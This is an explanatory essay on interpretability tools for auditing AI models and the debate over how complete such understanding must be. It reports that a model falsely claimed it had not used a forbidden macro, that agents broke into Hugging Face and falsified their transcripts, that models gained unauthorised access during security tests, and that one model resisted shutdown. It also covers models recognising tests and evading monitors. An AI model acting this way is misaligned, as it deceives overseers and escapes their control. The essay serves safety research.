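Auditors who use SAEs and circuits still have to do a lot of interpretation. A newer approach trains a language model to describe activations in words. An activation oracle, for example, answers questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in. Oracles were among the strongest internal tools in *AuditBench*, but their answers are often wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four oracles on a task in which a model conceals a secret word, and found them correct on 17% to 65% of samples. Current oracles also give auditors no reliable estimate of when to trust an answer.

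In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a description z of a few paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average squared error

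‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The descriptions thus take the place of an SAE's list of active features. The finished autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The formula doesn't require z to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers train the verbaliser on ordinary summaries of texts, then penalise it for drifting too far. They checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

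The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentions. Statements about general themes are more reliable than details, and so are statements that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check claims about the model's internal processing, which are the claims that matter to an auditor.

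Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool on the model with the invented Oxford study, using agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model had learned that its odd behaviors matched documented biases of reward models. Agents that could only talk to the model and read the descriptions succeeded without any training data. An SAE trained on the same general text did not help, because it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects chocolate with the other biases.

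This is the clearest success for an internal tool in an audit, but it has limits. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching was enough and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. The result depended on which layer the tool read, and descriptions from two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models.

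The verbaliser also starts as a copy of the suspect model, so it was trained on the invented study too. Some of what it writes may come from its own memory, prompted by the activation. That is acceptable in an audit as long as the verbaliser doesn't inherit the suspect model's tendency to withhold information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that activation readers can acquire this tendency. Researchers trained oracles on the activations of models that hide a particular word, and the oracles became unable to detect that word.

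Results on other tasks are less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores each tool by how much it helps an agent predict a model's behaviour. Giving the agent all the descriptions from such an autoencoder did not improve its predictions.

### Does the model recognise a test?

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a safety test may write "this looks like a test", where anyone can read it. If it doesn't write this, its output may look the same as honest good behaviour.

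*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes a 2025 case in which Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some tests. The perfect score therefore depended partly on the model recognising the tests, and the researchers could not have learned this from the score alone.

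Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later looked for unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, which gave it a chance to blackmail him. It declined and did not question the scenario in its written reasoning. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

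The researchers drew 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses were suspicious on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) counted as suspicious, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate also changed in the expected direction when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test.

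On the blackmail test, however, reading the responses revealed more suspicion than the descriptions did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and only a few of those tokens showed suspicion. If 1% of the tokens show it, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

An obvious baseline would be to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but object that the question may prompt the model to reach a conclusion it had not reached before, and that a deceptive model could lie. Both objections are reasonable, but directly comparing their method with this baseline would provide better evidence.

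### Investigating real misbehaviour

Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release included several faults that nobody had planted.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the output did not show why. The tool's descriptions indicated that, long before it answered, the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This made the researchers suspect that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The tool helped by suggesting the cause, but anyone who had already guessed it could have run the same search.

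In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The transcript alone doesn't show whether it planned to deceive the user or just trusted its own arithmetic. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph also showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and relied more on that result than on the tool's. Both findings favour the explanation that the model trusted its own arithmetic, although it did register that something was wrong.

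In the third case, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. The false statement was visible in the output, but the descriptions also referred to misleading whoever would grade the work, a motive the model's written reasoning never mentioned.

None of these investigations included a second team working without internal tools, so it is unknown how much such a team would have missed. The investigations do show that the tools are useful for suggesting causes that researchers can then check by other means.

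The need for such work grew in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described incidents in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that investigations of incidents like these often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily in them.

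In the best-known incident of the year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a post on his personal blog, that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. Their 91-page report doesn't contain the word "activation". The agents had tried to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of those the investigators evaluated had been altered in places. Henry takes this as a reason to look inside models. But he also quotes OpenAI's statement that a simpler method, its existing monitor of written reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

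### Monitors in production

A monitor runs on every conversation, so it has to use little compute. Linear probes meet this requirement, and DeepMind's researchers recommended them for monitoring after the probes outperformed their SAEs. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when an agent is cheating on its task, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons can serve as rougher detectors when there are no labelled examples to train a probe on.

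Any such monitor now has a strong competitor in asking the model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. The model has already processed the text, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

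Self-assessment suits cases in which the user is misbehaving and the model is honest. A misbehaving model may not report its own behavior. The usual alternative is to read the model's written reasoning, but that may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, internal tools could become more effective than reading the written reasoning, even if the tools don't improve.

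Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, given how often the descriptions contain false details. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

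The table sets the internal tools against their baselines. It counts linear probes as a baseline, although they also read activations.

| Task | Best internal tool tested | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect harmful intent behind unfamiliar jailbreaks | SAE probe | Linear probe (AUROC 0.999) | Baseline |
| Classify text with scarce data or bad labels | SAE probe | Other probes and classifiers | Baseline, with occasional exceptions |
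| Steer a model towards a concept | Trained steering vectors | Prompting | Baseline, by less than at first |
| Find one of 14 planted behaviours | Activation oracle or steering | Varied prompts written by a second model (58.0%) | Baseline |
| Find the cause of a planted objective without training data | Activation-to-text tool | Conversation, with or without an SAE | Internal tool |
| Find the same cause by searching the data that contain it | Activation-to-text tool | Search alone | No gain from the internal tool |
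| Notice unspoken suspicion of a test | Activation-to-text tool (above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations) | Reading the response (above 5% on 1 of 16) | Internal tool, but nobody compared it with asking the model |
| Trace a real fault to its cause | Activation-to-text tool and attribution graphs | None tested | Unknown |

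## Can knowledge of the internals show that a model is safe, and how complete must it be?

Engineers who trace one fault to its cause still don't know whether the model has others. Before releasing a model, they would like to know that it has no hidden tendency to deceive people or seek power. Behavioural tests cannot settle this, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it detected signs of a test.

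### A brain scan for AI

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers could find such problems by looking inside the model. He compared questioning a model about its intentions to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including dishonesty, power-seeking and the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again.

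Amodei bet strongly that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. He therefore called for more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China that might gain a year or two.

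This argument doesn't depend on complete understanding. Amodei expects each advance to make problems easier to diagnose, so partial success would still make powerful AI safer. He acknowledges that researchers had found only some of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet: over 30 million features, when the model might represent a billion concepts or more. On those figures, they had found at most about 3%. Most features in the largest dictionary were dead, which lowers that maximum to about 1%.

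### Are models too complex to explain?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers would not get such a scan by studying neurons and circuits. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, shares Amodei's concern about dangerous models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a large model is a complex system, with a huge number of parts and many weak connections between them. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists, for instance, don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a terabyte of weights has an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, since a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation existed, they argue, engineers could probably replace the model with a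 far simpler one. They add that an explanation that keeps the main patterns but drops the exceptions would fail in the unusual cases where accidents tend to happen.

The point about exceptions is stronger than the one about length. Engineers can answer questions about an operating system by looking up the relevant part, even though nobody can keep track of the whole system at once. A very long explanation of a model could likewise be useful if people could find the part they needed. But they would also have to know that nothing elsewhere changed the answer, and they could not know this from an explanation that leaves out rare cases.

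Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that looked promising and then disappointed. In 2020, for example, researchers found that some saliency maps barely changed when they set layers of the model to random values. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, uses for one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns on interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

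That verdict is too harsh for the end of 2026, because Anthropic's activation-to-text tool has helped agents find the cause of a planted objective, which they missed when they could only talk to the model. Some of the failures also have little to do with circuits. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to show which inputs matter, not what the model computes from them.

As an alternative, they recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers might, for instance, find the pattern that accompanies honesty and strengthen it. This is close to the probing and steering that many mechanistic researchers already do, so the dispute is mostly about the level at which to describe a model. One reader of the essay reported a study that drew on both approaches. Of 15 features in a small model, 13 had almost no effect alone, but some groups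 of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature.

However, working at a higher level does not remove the problem of exceptions. Even when the pattern for dishonesty is inactive, the model may be dishonest in a way the pattern does not capture.

### One layer among several

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, took a middle position the same month. He does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, either from their internals or from their outputs. A sufficiently intelligent system could evade tests of its behaviour. Internal methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check the results against, and it is hard to prove that a model is not deceptive. Nanda still wants more of this research because several imperfect safeguards together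 can be better than any one alone.

Nanda told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin suggests that people could muddle through if they detected 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and used other methods to fill the gaps. But he also raised the objection to Nanda that the deception could be in the 10%, or even the 1%, that nobody understands.

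Layered safeguards help more when they fail in different cases. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 20% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if 5% of deceptive models are skilled enough to evade all three, the combined miss rate is at least 5%. An internal tool is therefore most valuable if it catches models that the other safeguards miss, even if it catches fewer deceptive models overall.

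### From "none found" to "none exists"

Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which researchers have examined 30% of a model's computation. If these researchers find no dangerous mechanism, how much should that reassure anyone?

Let p be the chance, before the search, that the model contains such a mechanism. Let c be the share of the computation examined and d the chance that the researchers recognise the mechanism if it lies in that share. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it exists although they found nothing is

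p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

The table starts from a chance of 20%.

| Share examined | Chance of recognising the mechanism there | Remaining chance that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 16% |
| 30% | 100% | 15% |
| 90% | 80% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 99% | 0.25% |

Researchers who examine only 30% of a model's computation learn little about the whole, even with a perfect method. They could also examine all of it and still fail to recognise some of the mechanisms they looked at.

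The true figures could be worse, because researchers tend to begin with the parts that are easiest to read. They could also be better if a mechanism is spread over many components. If it has ten components in unrelated places, a random 30% of the model has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including at least one. But researchers would still have to recognise that fragment, which might look harmless by itself.

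Researchers also don't agree on what 30% of a computation means. They could count neurons, the variance in the activations, or the share of the model's behaviour they can predict, and these measures can differ greatly. For example, the directions that the Jacobian lens finds account for at most a tenth of the variance but carry much of a model's multi-step recall.

Even a perfect list of features would not be a complete account of a model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that features interact through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them all orthogonal. If one feature writes along the direction d and another reads along the direction e, the connection between them is d · e, which is nonzero when the directions overlap, even if the features are unrelated. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference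 weights" for connections that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or harm it.

Many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A backdoor that joins a rare trigger to a harmful action could look the same until somebody supplied the trigger, so an auditor might reasonably dismiss it as an accident.

The researchers could therefore report that they examined 30% of the model's neurons on a particular set of prompts and found no mechanism for deception there, but they could not conclude that the model has no such mechanism. They should also report how often their method detects mechanisms planted to test it.

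Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. If 3,000 test conversations contain no deception, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for conversations of the same kind, and only if the model does not behave differently when it detects a test. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's descriptions of itself also cannot, on their own, establish that it has no hidden objective.

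How complete the knowledge must be depends on the claim. Researchers can show that a model is dangerous by finding just one dangerous mechanism, and they can explain a single incident with enough evidence to choose between a few explanations. Nanda told Wiblin about a model that sometimes prevented its own shutdown while solving maths problems, which his team investigated without needing to examine its activations. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it simply thought the problems took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting.

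To rule out every hidden danger in a model, researchers would need to understand nearly all of it, including how it responds to inputs that nobody has tried. Even that would not show that the model is safe to release, because people can misuse a model that has no hidden aims. For example, the knowledge of toxic substances that helps a doctor could also help a poisoner.

### Four classes of risk

Barez and colleagues sort the risks of relying on mechanistic interpretability into four classes:

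- **Epistemic risks:** people gain false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding.
- **Operational risks:** a method that worked in the laboratory fails once the model is in use.
- **Adversarial risks:** malicious people exploit what researchers have learned.
- **Opportunity costs:** the work takes money and researchers away from better safeguards.

Nanda gave Wiblin an example of false confidence. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, as if the fact had been replaced. Nanda thinks the edit instead added a signal for Rome strong enough to drown out the one for Paris. If someone mentions the tower and then asks in which city Barack Obama was born, such a model may answer "Rome". The same mistake would be more serious with biological weapons. A company might publish a model's weights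 because it believed it had erased that knowledge when it had only suppressed it, and suppression is fairly easy to undo.

Researchers can also mistake chance results for real findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the neuroscientists had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance. An "MRI for AI" could fail in the same way. If researchers tested 12 million features for a link to deception, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 12,000 unrelated features would pass.

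The field's results also include examples of the other classes of risk. SAE probes for harmful intent did worse on unfamiliar prompts, and a monitor might do the same after release. Anyone with a chat model's weights can use the direction that makes it refuse requests to remove those refusals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now regrets how it spent much of 2024.

### DeepMind chooses measurable problems

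In December 2025 that team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team was disappointed with its own progress towards that goal and with that of others. Most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, which involves large models, complex environments, long written reasoning and actions in the world. More capable models had also made it possible to study safety problems that were once hypothetical.

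The team now starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and picks a "proxy task" to measure progress towards it. Examples include discovering the hidden goal of a specially trained model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers try simple methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail.

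The team's favourite example is Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. This revealed that its earlier perfect score was misleading, without requiring an understanding of the whole mechanism.

The team cites its own SAE research as an example of what to avoid. The researchers spent months reducing reconstruction error without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let them do. They learned more from testing predictions on practical tasks, with poor results in several cases.

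*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves open the possibility that more ambitious work could succeed with time and investment. By its own standard, the team should reconsider if a method from that work solved a relevant proxy task that simpler methods had failed to solve.

Critics have objected to both the measurements and the short time horizon. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change, but warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. A tool for finding planted objectives might become very good at detecting traces of the invented documents used to teach them, but no better at finding an objective that arose naturally. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further, arguing that pursuing measurable effects will crowd out understanding. Another reader doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance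 how their theories would be useful. That is a good reason for some people to follow their curiosity, but a company that releases a new model every few months also has to decide what to check before the next release.

### Gao's defence of complete understanding

The same month, Leo Gao argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should still try to understand neural networks fully. Gao led OpenAI's research on models with few connections, but wrote the post as a personal opinion.

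Gao gives two reasons, the first of which concerns diagnosis. A programmer can look for a fault by making a program print a few values at a time, but many such experiments can add up to a confusing picture. A debugger shows the program's internal state at each step, so the programmer may see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is secretly scheming.

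The second reason is that future AI may differ greatly from today's models. Engineers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working. Gao compares working without this knowledge to fixing software by changing settings at random until the problem disappears.

Gao also denies that the ambitious goal is too vague to measure. One test is to replace a feature's activations with values predicted from its explanation and see whether the model still works. Another is to test a circuit with causal scrubbing, the strict method that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used on Casper's puzzles. Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers have to begin with weaker ones. Goodfire has since applied a form of the first test to single neurons with some success, but did not replace a whole model this way.

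Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. The 26 attention heads in the gift-sentence circuit have 1,664 channels in total. OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity using circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be readable. He hopes researchers will next produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2.

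One commenter thought full understanding was impossible because a model learns far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The commenter also thought that looking up one part at a time would not be enough, since something elsewhere in the model could invalidate the answer. If Gao would accept strong but incomplete evidence, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

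Another reader answered that complete understanding might remain more reliable when developers act on it. If they repeatedly train a model until a detector stops flagging it, they may teach it to hide the problem from the detector. Developers who understood the cause of the problem could correct the cause instead. The same risk applies to Amodei's plan to scan, treat and scan again, because the second scan is good evidence only if the treatment has not taught the model to evade it.

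Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. He names no result that would change his mind. But if years of work failed to produce an interpretable GPT-1, there would be little reason to expect the approach to succeed on a model thousands of times larger.

### Anthropic changes course

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done more than any other to promote the ambitious goal, also moved away from it. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that the team now prioritises research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main aim had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour, but a complete account had proved difficult.

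The other reasons were more urgent. Models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. The UK's AISI had warned in May 2026 that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Anthropic also had to investigate real incidents and wanted to anticipate how training would affect a model's later behaviour.

The team still does basic research. Lindsey describes new work on models' cognition at different levels of abstraction, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended. The argument for urgency would weaken if new models wrote out more of their reasoning. There would also be less reason to reject full decomposition if somebody found a faithful and practical way to do it for a large model.

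The change is consistent with Amodei's essay, since a tool could detect most problems without explaining every component. But the team did not yet trust its internal monitors as a main defence, so it was still some way from the goal for 2027.

### Six orientations

The pragmatic and ambitious programmes are two of six "orientations" into which Barez and colleagues sort the field. The table gives their ratings.

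| Orientation | Main aim | Time to impact | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Improve safety without complete understanding | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Understand all the causes of a model's behaviour | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities and mechanisms form in training | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and control what training will produce | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
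| Introspective | Train models to explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
| Automated | Have software find and describe mechanisms | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The "high" rating for the ambitious orientation describes what complete understanding would provide if anyone had it. Barez and colleagues recommend this orientation to people who want to guarantee in the long term that a model has no harmful behaviour, and the pragmatic one to people who need to act soon. Researchers can combine the two.

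Another route to safety is to study and shape a model over the course of its training. If the model never learns something dangerous, researchers don't have to find it later. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which researchers filtered hazardous information out of the training data, and restoring it then took substantially more fine-tuning. In other studies, activations measured before fine-tuning helped to predict how well a model would behave afterwards. Outsiders can seldom do such work, because it requires the training data and copies of the model from different stages of training.

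Introspective methods are the easiest to use, since anyone can ask a model why it gave an answer. But the model may invent a plausible reason, change its account when someone rewords the question, or lie. Barez and colleagues therefore treat its explanations as hypotheses. If a model cites a fact as the reason for its answer, researchers can change that fact in its activations and see whether the answer changes.

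### Could AI agents do the whole analysis?

Complete understanding may become more practical if AI agents do most of the research. One of the readers who defended *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* counted on this, and argued that research that looks very limited today could succeed with ten years of effort and a great deal of AI labour.

The argument is convincing for labelling components. A researcher who spent one working day on each of Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million MLP neurons would need about 6,400 years. If an agent could do the same work for a dollar per neuron, it would cost $1.6 million, which a large AI company could afford. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, many of the labels might be good.

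Explaining how the neurons work together is harder. The same model has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons, so explaining them at a dollar per pair would cost $1.3 trillion. Most pairs probably do not matter, but agents would need a reliable way to decide which ones to skip, and a dangerous mechanism could depend on a pair that is almost never active.

Someone also has to check the agents' work. Barez and colleagues point out that if one model writes all the explanations, it can repeat the same mistake in every one. Agents may also report only their successes, or tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. If developers use the results to improve the interpreting model, its errors could reinforce themselves.

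Barez and colleagues propose that human experts review a random sample of the automated explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which had already passed other checks. Software would generate each explanation several times to look for contradictions, and would test some explanations by intervening on the model. Auditors would plant features designed to fool the agents, and measure the agents' error rate on features whose function people already know. Regulators would treat an automated finding as a hypothesis until it had passed such checks.

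The human review alone would take one person between seven and eight years of full-time work. Qwen3-32B's neurons have 3.3 million poles, so a 5% sample is 165,000 descriptions, which would take 13,750 hours to review at five minutes each.

A team could manage that, and would get a good estimate of how often the agents are wrong. But if only one description concealed a dangerous mechanism, the sample would have a 5% chance of including it. Otherwise, causal tests and planted features would have to catch it, which they could do only if the mechanism resembled something the auditors thought to test for. A second AI could check every description, as Barez and colleagues also suggest, but it might make the same mistakes if it was trained on similar data.
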